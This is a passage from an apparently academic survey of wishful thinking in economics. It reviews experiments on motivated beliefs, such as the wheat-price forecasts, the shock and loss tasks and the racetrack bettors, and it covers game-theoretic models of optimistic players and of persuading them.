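Mayraz designed an experiment in which the subjects had nothing to argue about. He showed 145 Oxford students 12 charts of wheat prices, adapted from stock prices. Each chart ended some time before day 100, and the students had to predict the price on that day. The price was always between £4,000 and £16,000. In half the sessions the students played farmers, who would sell their wheat at the day-100 price, and in the other half they played bakers, who would have to buy wheat at that price. Both groups saw the same charts, and in most sessions students received £1 in cash for each £1,000 of profit on paper. An accurate forecast earned a bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session.

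The farmers' forecasts averaged £10,118 and the bakers' £9,728, a gap of £390. If the roles made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in the farmers' favour about once in 600 experiments. The estimate rises to £452 without the 13 students who admitted they hadn't always reported their best guess, or to £430 without four students with extreme forecasts instead. The effect is modest in every version, since £390 is only about 3 per cent of the possible range. The student with the lowest forecasts was a farmer.

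The true gap in beliefs may be larger, because a cautious farmer had a reason to forecast too low. She would then collect the bonus when her wheat sold badly, and so insure herself a little. Mayraz also considered whether students had found the task hopeless and written down whatever price they would have liked. In that case the least confident students should have been the most biased, but the gap was £276 among the less confident half and £628 among the more confident. (The difference is smaller, and could easily be chance, when the 13 students are put back in.)

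He also found a gap of £635 for the six charts that students felt least sure about and £269 for the other six. This agrees with his formula, in which the bias grows with the variance of the forecast. The effect of the bonuses was more surprising. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the bias should shrink in proportion as the bonus grows. The last column of the table applies that rule to the £382 in the first row.

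| Largest bonus | Students | Gap, all students | Gap without the four extreme forecasters | Gap if it shrank in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 75 | £206 | £382 | £382 |
| £2 | 26 | £461 | £320 | £191 |
| £5 | 44 | £662 | £575 | £76 |

The gap didn't shrink, and Mayraz's tests reject the proportional rule but not the hypothesis that the bonus makes no difference, so the apparent increase may be due to chance. Mayraz also suggests that a bigger bonus may persuade more students to study the chart, and that only a student who has formed an opinion can have a biased one.

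However, the bonus was a weak deterrent to bias. If a student's forecasts were typically £1,500 out, moving each one by £195, half the gap between the groups, would add less than 2 per cent to her average squared error. Her bias would therefore cost her only pennies, even in the £5 sessions. The result is evidence against a model in which people adjust their beliefs to costs this small, but it is much weaker evidence about people who could lose a house through wishful thinking.

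*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Samir Huseynov, Mykel Taylor and Charles Martinez found apparent pessimism instead in 2022, when they repeated the experiment with the same two roles. Perhaps their participants hedged more than Mayraz's did. But if hedging can reverse the result, forecasts that people make for money are a poor measure of how optimistic they are.

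### Guessing first and looking afterwards

In an experiment by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, participants guessed which of two types a pattern would belong to, then saw the pattern and classified it. They could earn money for both answers. Their classifications leaned towards their guesses, as if they wanted to have been right. Mayraz points out that this tendency was stronger when the large bonus was for the guess than when it was for the classification.

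That comparison makes the guess more valuable and, at the same time, an honest classification less valuable. Engelmann and colleagues raise the more basic problem that someone who has guessed one type may see it because she expects it, not because she wants it. The same bias appeared in a control condition in which the researchers had weakened the reward for self-deception. If a coin had made each guess for her, she would have had the same money at stake without the expectation.

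### Shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that fear might influence beliefs more than the prospect of a prize. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for about a seventh of a second and said whether the stripes leaned left or right. On each trial, if the stripes leaned in one particular direction, the person had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Each participant had helped to set the strength of the shocks, at a level they rated 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and accuracy earned them money.

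Participants were right about 72.3 per cent of the harmless patches and 68.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. A habit of saying "left" couldn't produce this difference, because the dangerous direction changed from one block of trials to the next. The later experiments took place online and replaced the shocks with money.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | What they feared | Extra accuracy on harmless patterns |
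|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | The tilt of one patch | An electric shock | 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | The tilt of one patch | Losing a fifth of their starting money | 17 points |
| 3 | 426 | The general tilt of eight patches in a row | Losing £1 | 4 points |
| 4 | 407 | Whether red or blue dots were in the majority | Losing £1 | 8 points |
| 5, as losses | 300 | The tilt of one patch | Losing 50p | 14 points |
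| 5, as gains | 300 | The tilt of one patch | Failing to gain 50p | −5 points |

Fear does not seem to have simply made people see badly. If it had, they should have been most accurate in trials without any possible loss, but their accuracy there fell between their accuracy for harmless and harmful patterns. Nor do they seem to have been trying to prevent the loss by giving the right answer. After experiments 2 to 4, 81 per cent correctly said that their answers had no influence on losses, and these people showed almost the same bias as the rest.

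A choice between two answers is still a rough measure of belief. Someone who has no idea which way the stripes lean in 17 per cent of trials, and answers "harmless" in all of those trials, will be 17 points more accurate on harmless patterns than on the others without having changed any belief. Answering this way does not lower her expected bonus, since both answers are equally likely to earn it. This would also explain why the bias was larger for harder patterns, where people more often have to guess.

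The first experiment partly answers this, because participants also reported how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewards honesty. On average they gave the dangerous pattern a probability of 48.57 per cent, when the true figure was 50. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it comes from 60 people. The larger experiments didn't ask for probabilities. Hopeful tie-breaking also doesn't explain the last row of the table, where people leaned towards the answer that meant they had won nothing.

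### Studies that found little or nothing

Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu's *The elusive wishful thinking effect* (1995) reports a series of experiments on wishful thinking. In some, people saw a grid in two colours or a jar of beads and estimated the chance of drawing one of the colours at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In another, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would change by more than 20 points in a week. Those promised a prize if it did thought such a change no more likely than those promised a prize if it didn't. Bar-Hillel and Budescu found only slight evidence of wishful thinking, in stories about two rivals, when they promised participants a prize if a particular rival won.

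Other studies have looked at how people respond to news. If hope shapes belief, good news should change people's beliefs more than bad news of the same strength. Kai Barron tested this in 2021 by varying how much money people would get in each state and giving them signals of known reliability. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao 2026) reports that Barron's participants came close to Bayes' rule on average and didn't respond significantly more to good news than to bad. In a 2017 experiment by Gary Charness and Chetan Dave, people who had a reason to prefer one state followed Bayes' rule more closely overall than people who had none.

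In one of two 2019 papers, Alexander Coutts tested for wishful thinking in three tasks and, according to Engelmann and colleagues, found it in only one. The other, *Good news and bad news are still news*, compared how people updated on news about their own performance, news about money and news in which they had no interest. Their updating was lopsided in much the same way in all three cases. Because people departed from Bayes' rule even when they had no interest in the news, the same departure for news about money does not by itself show that desire caused it.

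Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that stakes make both good and bad events seem more likely, because people mistake their own arousal for a sign that something will happen. This would cause both optimism and pessimism. Laura de Molière and Adam Harris couldn't reproduce the link between stakes and judged likelihood in 2016, and their combined analysis of the evidence favoured no effect.

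### Ambiguity, fear and the form of the question

The evidence in these studies was less ambiguous than in the positive ones. Participants could count beads in a jar, at least roughly, and Barron's participants knew how reliable their signals were. A glimpse of a striped patch or half a price chart is harder to interpret. Results within the positive experiments also suggest that ambiguity matters. In the shock experiment the bias was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest, and it grew with difficulty in all of the first four experiments.

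This can't be the whole explanation. The stock market's movement over a week is at least as hard to predict as the farmers' wheat, yet Bar-Hillel and Budescu found no wishful thinking there. Qiao also describes a 2025 experiment by Hu and Papadokonstantaki on news about people's own abilities. The bias was strongest when participants knew how accurate the news was and vanished when the accuracy was ambiguous.

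The fifth experiment by Engelmann and colleagues tested whether possible harms affect beliefs differently from possible gains. One group started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a bad pattern appeared. The other gained 50p whenever a good pattern appeared. Both groups had the same possible totals over 32 trials and could expect to end with £8. The first group reported more anxiety and less excitement, and showed a bias of 14 points. The second group was 5 points more accurate on patterns that paid nothing, which is a bias towards pessimism.

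Engelmann and colleagues suggest that the second group was hedging, since someone who answers "no gain" has a chance of the accuracy bonus if she gains nothing. In support, they found that the pessimism was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as fond of risk. But the same hedge was available in the loss version, and the sums were tiny. The explanation works only if people notice the hedge just when they are thinking about gains. As Engelmann and colleagues say, people may be less likely to think of using a bonus to offset a loss.

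If wishful thinking depends on fear, the mixed results with prizes make more sense. Mayraz's result then looks like the exception, because his farmers and bakers could only gain.

Wishful thinking also depends on how the question is asked. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found it when people had to predict an outcome, but not when they stated a probability or a level of confidence. Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues add in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2022), an earlier version of their paper, that the effect appeared in experiments where drawing a marked card meant winning or losing money, but not in related settings. People who must answer yes or no may let their hopes decide when the odds are close, but they don't have to pick a side if they can answer "45 per cent".

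Asking for a number doesn't remove the problem. Bauer and Wolff (2018) found that different ways of asking for a belief produced different biases, and they doubt that any "innocent" method exists. With one wording, people adjusted the belief they reported to suit something they had already done.

### Two explanations for one ball

Qiao's September 2026 experiment gave people exact odds but two ways to interpret what they saw. Participants looked at two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y, with different mixtures of purple and orange balls. A computer chose X or Y with stated odds, chose a cart with even odds, and drew a ball from that urn in that cart. Participants saw the ball's colour but not the cart, and reported how likely it was that the urn was X. In one block of questions they earned the same whichever urn it was, and in another they earned more if it was X.

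An invented case shows why the two carts matter. Suppose X and Y are equally likely and the ball is orange.

| | Orange balls in X | Orange balls in Y | Overall chance of orange | Probability of X, given orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 30% | 80% | 55% | 27% |
| Cart B | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Someone who follows Bayes' rule considers both carts and gives X a probability of 48 per cent. But some people settle on whichever explanation fits better and ignore the other. Cart A makes an orange ball slightly more likely, so they choose cart A and answer 27 per cent.

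Suppose both kinds of person want X, and so give it 30 per cent more weight. The Bayesian's answer rises from 48 to 54 per cent. For the other person, the extra weight also makes cart B look like the better fit, because an orange ball from cart B is evidence for X. She switches to cart B, and her answer rises from 27 to 75 per cent.

Qiao used the equal-pay block to sort the participants. More than 60 per cent behaved like Bayesians, about 17 per cent picked the best-fitting cart, and the rest were "non-movers". Paying more for X raised its reported probability by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among those who picked the best-fitting cart and 0.5 among the Bayesians, so about a sixth of the participants accounted for most of the effect. The difference between these two groups held under several other ways of sorting people, including one that put a third of them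 in the best-fit group.

The equal-pay answers were used both to sort people and as the benchmark for measuring their bias, so chance errors in them could affect both. But there is no obvious reason for such errors to favour X. As predicted, people were more biased when the two carts fitted almost equally well, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The near-zero effect among the Bayesians fits Barron's result. When the odds are known, hope seems to have little effect on beliefs, except among people who can change their explanation.

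### Beliefs after a real choice

Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose their own stakes, so the reasons for a choice are hard to separate from its effects. To address this, Robert Knox and James Inkster (1968) compared bettors at almost the same point in the process. Of 141 people making $2 bets on horses at a racetrack, they questioned 69 just before they paid and 72 just after. On a seven-point scale, the median rating of their horse's chances was 3.48 before paying and 4.81 after.

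News about the horses can hardly explain such a large change, because so little time separated the two groups. Selection might explain some of it, since people questioned before paying could still change their minds, and the first group may have included doubters who would never have gone on to bet. Pride may also have affected the answers because, as Mayraz points out, backing a winning horse makes a person look clever as well as earning them money. Giving people tickets on horses picked at random would separate the effect of money from that of pride.

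Selection is a particularly serious problem in studies of voting, because people vote for candidates they already like. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ebonya Washington's *Sticking with Your Vote* (2009) therefore compared young Americans who had been old enough to vote in a presidential election with similar people who had been too young. Two years after the election, opinions of the president were two to three times as polarised among those who had been eligible. The paper also compared opinions of senators elected in presidential years, when turnout is high, with opinions of those elected in other years, and found a smaller effect.

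Comparing people by their birthdays is much better than comparing them by their votes. But those allowed to vote are slightly older, and being allowed to vote may lead them to follow the campaign and hear more arguments, which may by itself make them disagree more. The surveys also measured people's approval of a politician, so they show a change in attitude more clearly than a change in the probability people assign to any state.

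Yeşim Orhun, Alain Cohn and Collin Raymond's *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (2021) studied employees who were due to return to their workplaces during the pandemic, a case close to that of the worker with the solvents. As the date approached, the employees became more optimistic about how returning would affect their own risk of infection. Burgh and Melo cite the study as evidence of wishful thinking.

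Its value depends on who set the return dates. If workers chose their own, those who already thought the office was safe would go back sooner, so people with early dates would be more optimistic without any self-deception. People with early dates may also have more evidence that the office is safe. Employers may recall staff when local infections are falling, and staff who are about to return may have just heard about new ventilation or spaced-out desks. A good comparison would be a colleague who had the same information but was staying at home, as in the observer test.

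Engelmann and colleagues describe another study from the same period, by Marco Islam, in which people deciding whether to go to a coffee shop played down the danger to others but not the danger to themselves. This looks more like making an excuse than seeking comfort, and it suggests that some beliefs that follow a choice serve to justify it.

### As the answer comes closer

The students in Chen's example, who grew gloomier about their exam marks as the results approached, seem to have been preparing for disappointment. Christoph Drobner's 2022 experiment tested this more directly. Participants received news about how well they had done compared with others. Those who didn't expect to find out the truth soon gave more weight to good news than to bad, while those who expected to find out immediately weighed both equally. Batmanov and Grigoryeva reproduced every table and figure in Drobner's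 paper from the original data.

Drobner's result shows people becoming less optimistic about their own performance, rather than pessimistic. Engelmann and colleagues found a hint of the same motive. Participants who said they tend to expect the worst showed somewhat less wishful thinking, though the link was clear only after the researchers excluded those who had struggled with the instructions.

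The returning workers instead grew more hopeful as the date approached. The shock experiment also found optimism when the outcome was only seconds away. The difference may be that an exam result ends the uncertainty, so a student who has hoped for too much will know it at once. A worker's first day back begins a period of danger without ending the uncertainty, so she has more to dread and no result to prepare for. The shock experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because a shock did end the uncertainty, at least when it came.

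### Bonuses, stakes and uncertainty

Mayraz, Caplin and Leahy, and Brunnermeier and Parker disagree mainly about the accuracy bonus.

| Change | Mayraz | Caplin and Leahy | Brunnermeier and Parker | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger bonus for accuracy | Same bias | Same bias | Less bias | Mostly the same bias |
| Larger stake | More bias | More bias | More bias | No clear change |
| More uncertainty | More bias | More bias | More bias | Usually more bias |
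| Same payoffs, described as gains instead of losses | Same bias | Same bias | Same bias | Optimism disappears |

The entry for Caplin and Leahy in the first row takes a short calculation. Suppose a farmer's unbiased forecast is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², and that she gains a for each pound on the price. Mayraz paid his students by a logarithmic rule, so her expected bonus, by her own beliefs, is b × Σ P(x) × ln P(x) plus a constant, where b is the size of the bonus. She therefore chooses P to maximise

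a × Σ P(x) × x + b × Σ P(x) × ln P(x) − D(P, p) ÷ k.

The solution is a normal distribution with mean μ + k × a × σ² and variance σ² × (1 − b × k), provided that b × k is less than 1. The bonus, b, doesn't appear in the mean. She expects to be right, so a larger bonus makes her surer of her forecast but doesn't make the forecast less hopeful.

Engelmann and colleagues found support for the view that bonuses do little by themselves. They made the bonus 20 to 200 times larger, and in the first three experiments the bias didn't fall significantly. Participants had noticed the money, since they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder. Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had a similar result outside the laboratory in 2012, when they offered American football fans up to $50 for accuracy and the fans remained optimistic about their own team.

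The fourth experiment shows when a larger bonus can reduce bias. People had up to 40 seconds to look at 100 dots and could count them. Those who said they never counted were right 73 per cent of the time, and a larger bonus didn't reduce their bias. Those who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and had little bias left to reduce. Those who sometimes counted became less biased when the bonus rose. The bonus seems to work by getting people to collect better evidence. Mayraz's formula implies this, because better evidence lowers the variance.

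In the second experiment, fear lowered accuracy on harmful patterns by about 11 percentage points when the bonus was £8, an expected loss of 87p. But hope also raised accuracy on harmless patterns, so accuracy over both kinds was only 2.7 points lower than when there was nothing to lose. In the fourth experiment there was hardly any difference. These results therefore do not show that people stay optimistic however much money they lose by it. Engelmann and colleagues reply that someone who is unsure which pattern she saw can only lower her expected earnings by slanting her answer. That is true, but the loss is tiny if she thinks the two patterns are almost equally likely.

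The evidence on stakes supports Mayraz's formula less well. When he halved the stakes, the gap between farmers and bakers was roughly half as large, as the formula predicts, but only 26 students took part in those sessions and the data fit an unchanged gap nearly as well. Engelmann and colleagues changed the stakes much more, raising the possible loss from 10p to £5. The bias rose by 2.7 points, which could be chance. If utility is proportional to money, an exponential tilt predicts a far larger rise. For example, if fear of losing 10p moved someone from even odds to 51 per cent, fear of losing £5 would move her log-odds fifty times as far, to a probability of 88 per cent.

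The £5 loss may not have felt fifty times as bad, because both losses were a fifth of what the person had started with. Average anxiety rose only from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale. Even so, the result fits a different kind of model, in which the size of the loss doesn't matter. Engelmann and colleagues propose one where self-deception carries no penalty up to some limit and is impossible beyond it, and Burgh and Melo's threshold model works in much the same way. Such models would also fit the racetrack bettors whose confidence didn't clearly rise with the size of their bets. A person who breaks ties hopefully would fit the result too, and she is hard to distinguish from someone with a limited capacity for self-deception with the present data.

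All three models get the effect of uncertainty broadly right, so that effect doesn't help to choose between them. In Mayraz's data, bias was greater for charts that people were unsure about, but also greater among people who were sure of themselves. His explanation is that an optimistic farmer expects both a high price and an accurate forecast, so her confidence is partly a symptom of the same bias. Engelmann and colleagues also found that the bias is a fairly stable trait. A person's score in half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with her score in the other half, which supports Mayraz's assumption that each person has her own coefficient of optimism.

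The last row of the table is a problem for all three models. In the fifth experiment, the loss and gain versions paid the same total for the same patterns, so any formula that uses only final payoffs must predict the same bias in both. In Mayraz's model this follows from shift-invariance, since adding the same amount to every payoff should not change beliefs. To produce optimism in one version and pessimism in the other, a model would have to measure payoffs from where the person thinks she started and explain why dread distorts belief more than hope does.

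## When the uncertain state is another person's choice

The farmers, the bakers and the people who judged striped patches were all unsure about something that no other player was choosing. Often, though, a person is unsure what someone else will do. If two people choose at the same moment and neither can affect the other, each can treat the other's choice as a state in Savage's sense.

Game theory, which studies such situations, mostly looks for Nash equilibria, in which each person predicts the other's choice correctly and responds as well as possible. In *Wishful Thinking in Strategic Environments*, Yildiz (2004) objects that economists had let optimists be wrong about things like the state of the market but assumed that they predicted one another's plans perfectly. Other people are usually harder to predict than the physical world, so there should be more room for wishful thinking about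 them.

### Hoping for the best from the other player

A wishful thinker in Yildiz's model considers every choice the other player might make, given what she knows about that player. She becomes certain of the one that would let her do best, and she plays her best reply to it. She is like Caplin and Leahy's optimist with no penalty for distorting beliefs.

In an invented game, Anna and Ben separately choose to go to a concert, a football match or a film. Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

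| | Ben goes to the concert | Ben goes to the match | Ben goes to the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna goes to the concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Anna goes to the match | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Anna goes to the film | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 3, 0 |

Anna enjoys an outing only if Ben is there, and she would most like to see the film with him. Ben gets nothing from the film and would rather watch the match alone.

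Yildiz finds what wishful thinkers might do by crossing out pairs of choices, one for Anna and one for Ben. For each pair, he compares the most Anna could get from her choice, counting only cases in which it is her best reply, with the most she could get from any choice given Ben's choice in the pair. He crosses out the pair if the second figure is higher, then applies the same test to Ben.

In one pair, Anna goes to the match and Ben to the concert. The most she can hope for at the match is 1. But if Ben is really going to the concert, she can't have ruled that out, so she could have hoped for 2 by going there herself. A wishful Anna would not have chosen the match, so the test removes this pair. It also removes all three pairs in which Ben sees the film, because the film is never his best reply. Five pairs remain. In two of them Anna goes to the film without Ben, which she may well do if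 she is sure he is coming.

Now suppose each also knows that the other is a wishful thinker. Anna then knows that Ben won't go to the film, so she has nothing to hope for there and doesn't go either. This second round leaves three possibilities: both go to the concert, both go to the match, or Anna goes to the concert and Ben to the match. Further rounds, in which each knows that the other knows, and so on, rule out nothing more.

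The two outcomes in which Anna and Ben go out together are the game's pure Nash equilibria, meaning equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. In the third possibility, Anna sits alone at the concert and Ben alone at the match, each having been certain that the other would come. This outcome is not an equilibrium.

Yildiz proves that this pattern is general. When it is common knowledge that both players are wishful thinkers (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on), every pure Nash equilibrium survives. In generic two-person games, which lack certain ties between payoffs, a player's choice survives only if it belongs to some pure Nash equilibrium.

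To see why, suppose that the crossing out has finished. Each of Ben's surviving choices has exactly one best reply among Anna's, so the choices form pairs, which we can rank by Anna's payoff. If Ben might be making his choice from the top pair, Anna can hope for the top payoff, so she makes her choice from that pair too. Ben's choice in the top pair can therefore only meet Anna's choice in that pair. But a wishful Ben always plays a best reply to some choice Anna might make, so his choice is a best reply to hers, and the top pair is an equilibrium. Ben's choice in the second pair can meet only Anna's choice in the first pair or the second. His best reply to her choice in the first pair is his own choice in that pair, so his choice in the second pair must be his best reply to hers in the second. The same argument works for each pair down the list.

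Knowing about each other's optimism therefore limits how optimistic Anna and Ben can be. Anna can no longer hope that Ben will act foolishly for her sake, only that they will end up in the equilibrium she prefers. If they ranked the equilibria in the same order, they would no longer disagree about which one to expect, and they would always meet.

The result has limits. With three players, repeated crossing out can leave choices that belong to no equilibrium, and in some games it leaves nothing. Suppose one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, with slightly uneven prizes. This game has no pure equilibrium, and repeated crossing out removes every pair of choices. Both players may be wishful thinkers, but it cannot be common knowledge that they are.

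Optimism about rivals can also hurt both sides without any confusion about where to meet. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. A firm's best reply to a rival's output of q is (12 − q) ÷ 2, so in equilibrium each makes 4 and the price is 4. A wishful firm expects its rival's output to be no higher than it really is, so it makes at least (12 − q) ÷ 2, where q is the rival's actual output. Adding this condition for both firms shows that total output is at least 8, and Yildiz concludes that the price can't be higher than in equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to make only 2, each makes 5, the price falls to 2, and each firm's profit falls from 16 to 10.

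### Cooperating as though it were catching

Anna's hopes don't depend on thinking she can make Ben do anything. In another kind of optimism, a person acts as though her choice made the other person more likely to choose the same way. *Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) uses this idea to explain why people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two strangers each decide whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs for a woman playing the game.

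| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 4 | 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but if both defect they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated. Standard theory predicts that everyone defects. In experiments, however, many people cooperate, even when they play only once and never learn who the other player is.

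A magical thinker believes that, with probability α, the other will do whatever she does, and that otherwise he will choose independently. Write q for the chance that he cooperates when he chooses independently. Then

V(cooperate) = α × 3 + (1 − α) × q × 3,

V(defect) = α × 1 + (1 − α) × [q × 4 + (1 − q) × 1].

With probability α, cooperating gets her 3 instead of 1, and otherwise it loses her 1. Her expected gain from cooperating is 2α − (1 − α), so she cooperates if α is above one third. In this game, q makes no difference.

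In equilibrium, her view of how people choose independently is correct. If α is spread evenly across the population from 0 to 1, a third of people defect, so q is 2/3. Four of these people would see the game as follows.

| α | Chance that the other cooperates, if she cooperates | The same chance, if she defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
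| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 1/3 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

In other games q does matter. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 6, the temptation to exploit others is greatest when most of them cooperate. The dividing line moves from one third to one half, and the share who cooperate falls from two thirds to one half.

Unlike the optimism in Caplin and Leahy's model, this belief shows clearly in people's choices. Daley and Sadowski list five conditions on how a group of people play across different prisoner's dilemmas, and prove that the conditions hold exactly when the group behaves as their model describes. An observer can then work out each person's α, for example by raising the gain from defecting until the person stops cooperating. If the person switches when the gain is 1 and mutual cooperation is worth 2 more than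 mutual defection, their α is one third.

One condition is that a bigger temptation to defect never turns a defector into a cooperator. A sufficiently altruistic player can violate it. If she expects the other player to defect and cares about his payoff, she becomes more willing to cooperate as his gain from exploiting her rises.

### Desire, evidence or influence

The formula for a magical thinker has the same form as Jeffrey's, with a different probability of the state for each act. A follower of the evidential rule would use it if she thought the other player was similar enough to her for her choice to be a sign of his, much as taking one box is a sign that the million is there in Newcomb's problem. Since she would like the other player to cooperate, wishful thinking also seems to be a possible explanation for the different probabilities.

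Desire is the weakest explanation. Whether a player cooperates or defects, she gets 3 more if the other player cooperates, so an exponential tilt raises her probability that the other player will cooperate by the same amount for both acts. Defecting still gets her 1 more. Yildiz's wishful thinker also defects, in the hope of getting 4. In several experiments that Daley and Sadowski cite, people who defected were more likely to predict that the other player would defect. Desire doesn't explain this either, because defectors had as much reason as cooperators to hope that the other player would cooperate.

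In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested how people choose when they already know the other player's choice. When the players chose at the same time, 37 per cent cooperated. Only about 15 per cent did so after learning that the other player had cooperated, and almost nobody did after learning that the other had defected. A wish to return kindness should have made cooperation more common among players who learned that the other had cooperated. A belief that one's own choice influences the other player's explains the drop, because nobody can influence a choice that has been made and announced. Evidential reasoning also explains it, because a player who knows what the other did doesn't need her own choice as evidence. A later experiment with many repetitions found some sign of the opposite pattern, perhaps because repetition made people think more about fairness.

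To separate evidence from influence, we need a case where a player doesn't know what the other has already chosen. Her choice is still as good a clue to the other's, but it comes too late to affect it. Morris and colleagues ran this comparison in 1998 and found more cooperation among people who moved first than among people who moved second, although neither saw the other's move. This favours the influence explanation. It also resembles Ellen Langer's report that people bet more on a coin about to be tossed than on one already tossed and hidden. However, people who move first may also feel they should set an example, which would raise cooperation without any odd belief about the other player.

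Daley and Sadowski say only that people act as if they had influence. Their account also fits the finding that when people play the same game repeatedly against new strangers, cooperation often falls at first and then settles above zero. Daley and Sadowski suggest that players gradually learn they have less influence than they thought.

Suppose now that there is no film and that Ben, like Anna, gets nothing from going out alone. Their choice between the concert and the match then also separates magical from wishful thinking. A magical Anna thinks Ben is more likely to go to his favourite if she goes to hers, and more likely to give way if she does. They miss each other in both cases, so her belief in influence gives her no reason to prefer either. A wishful Anna who knew nothing about Ben's plans would always go to the concert. According to Daley and Sadowski, people in experiments on this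 kind of game choose each option about as often as the standard equilibrium with random choices predicts. With these payoffs, a third of people would go to the other person's favourite, which wishful thinking as extreme as Yildiz's can't account for.

### Optimism about how payoffs move together

A player may predict her opponent correctly and still be unsure what her own options are worth. Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, study players who know how uncertain each option's payoff is on its own but not how the payoffs vary together. For example, a shop owner who tries different prices learns how unpredictable profits are at each price. But she never learns what she would have earned on the same day at another price, so she can't tell whether a bad day for one price would have been a good day for another.

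A choice of career illustrates this optimism. Suppose two careers look equally good to a woman, and each has an even chance of suiting her. A career's value rises by 1 if it suits her and falls by 1 if it doesn't. If both careers suit the same people, the better of the two adds 1 half the time and subtracts 1 half the time, for an average of 0. If the careers are unrelated, the average is 0.5. If each career suits exactly the people whom the other doesn't, one of them always suits her, and the average is 1. An optimist believes the last of these, so she is sure that one of the careers will suit her, even though she gives each only an even chance.

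In the model, the optimist chooses each option as often as she thinks it would turn out best. If the first career pays 0.5 more, someone who thinks both careers suit the same people always chooses the first. The optimist still chooses each half the time, because she thinks a good fit in the second would more than make up for the lower pay. In a game, the players are in equilibrium when each one's choice frequencies follow from this optimism, given how often the other actually chooses each option.

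With no uncertainty about payoffs, this is a Nash equilibrium. If the player considers only one possible connection between her options, it becomes a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of people who make random mistakes but less often make mistakes that would lose them more. For some assumptions about the uncertainty, the optimist chooses each option exactly as often as a player in the most common version of that model, in which nobody is optimistic, so choices alone could not show which description is right. Gui and Taşkesen illustrate the equilibrium with simulations. It is a possible account of behaviour, but the optimism itself has not yet been tested experimentally.

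### Advisers who know that their listener is hopeful

If a person's beliefs shift with the action she is considering, someone who understands this can try to use it to influence her. In *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*, Augias and Barreto (2022) add an adviser to Caplin and Leahy's model of an optimist. The adviser wants the optimist to take a particular action and commits in advance to a rule for what to report in each state. The optimist knows the rule, but her conclusion from the report is a distorted version of the one an unbiased person would reach.

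Suppose an adviser wants a client to take the standard bet. An unbiased client accepts only if the probability of the good state is at least 0.5. The adviser can give a favourable report whenever the state is good and two thirds of the time when it is bad. After a favourable report, the probability of the good state is exactly 0.5, so the client accepts. She gets a favourable report 80 per cent of the time. A client with a coefficient of optimism of 0.2 needs a probability of only 0.45, so the adviser can mislead her more often and get her to bet 89 per cent of the time.

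The effect reverses when the adviser recommends caution. In Augias and Barreto's health example, a person's risk of catching a disease is either 10 or 90 per cent. Falling ill lowers her payoff by 2. A preventive treatment lowers it by 0.5 and removes four fifths of the risk. Her expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | −0.20 | −1.80 |
| Treatment | −0.54 | −0.86 |

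An unbiased person takes the treatment if she thinks there is at least a 27 per cent chance that her risk is high. An optimist with a coefficient of 2 takes it only if the unbiased chance is at least 69 per cent. When the unbiased chance is 69 per cent, the optimist puts the chance that her risk is high at 8 per cent when she thinks about skipping the treatment and 53 per cent when she thinks about having it.

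If one person in five is at high risk, a health agency that always warns those people, and adds as many false alarms as people will tolerate, can get 75 per cent of unbiased people treated but only 29 per cent of these optimists. Telling everyone the truth would get 20 per cent treated. Augias and Barreto offer this as a reason why information campaigns often do little for preventive care, though inconvenience and distrust of doctors could have the same effect.

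Whether optimism makes an action easier to induce depends on how good the action's best result is and how far apart its results are. The standard bet has a better best result and a wider spread than refusing it, and the same is true of skipping the treatment compared with having it. When one action has the better best result and the other has the wider spread, the coefficient determines which one optimism favours. A mild optimist gains more from hope when the results are further apart, so she leans towards the action with the wider spread. A strong optimist is nearly certain of the best state whatever she does, so she leans towards the action with the better best result.

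Augias and Barreto also apply the model to a politician who needs a majority for a proposal that may turn out well or badly. The politician does best by saying just enough to persuade the voter in the middle. In their example with three voters, this report makes success exactly 50 per cent likely. The voters, whose coefficient is 2, then put the chance of success at 82, 73 and 18 per cent. No other report would divide them as much, although the politician does not aim to divide them. But this result depends on the assumption that each voter's belief follows his own vote. Once the proposal has passed, even a voter who opposed it does better if it succeeds, so he would become hopeful if his belief followed his actual stake.

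### Wishful bidders

A bidder in an auction is also unsure how much her rivals want the item. Chan and Kovach (2023), in *Selling to Wishful Thinkers*, assume that she too readily believes they don't want it much.

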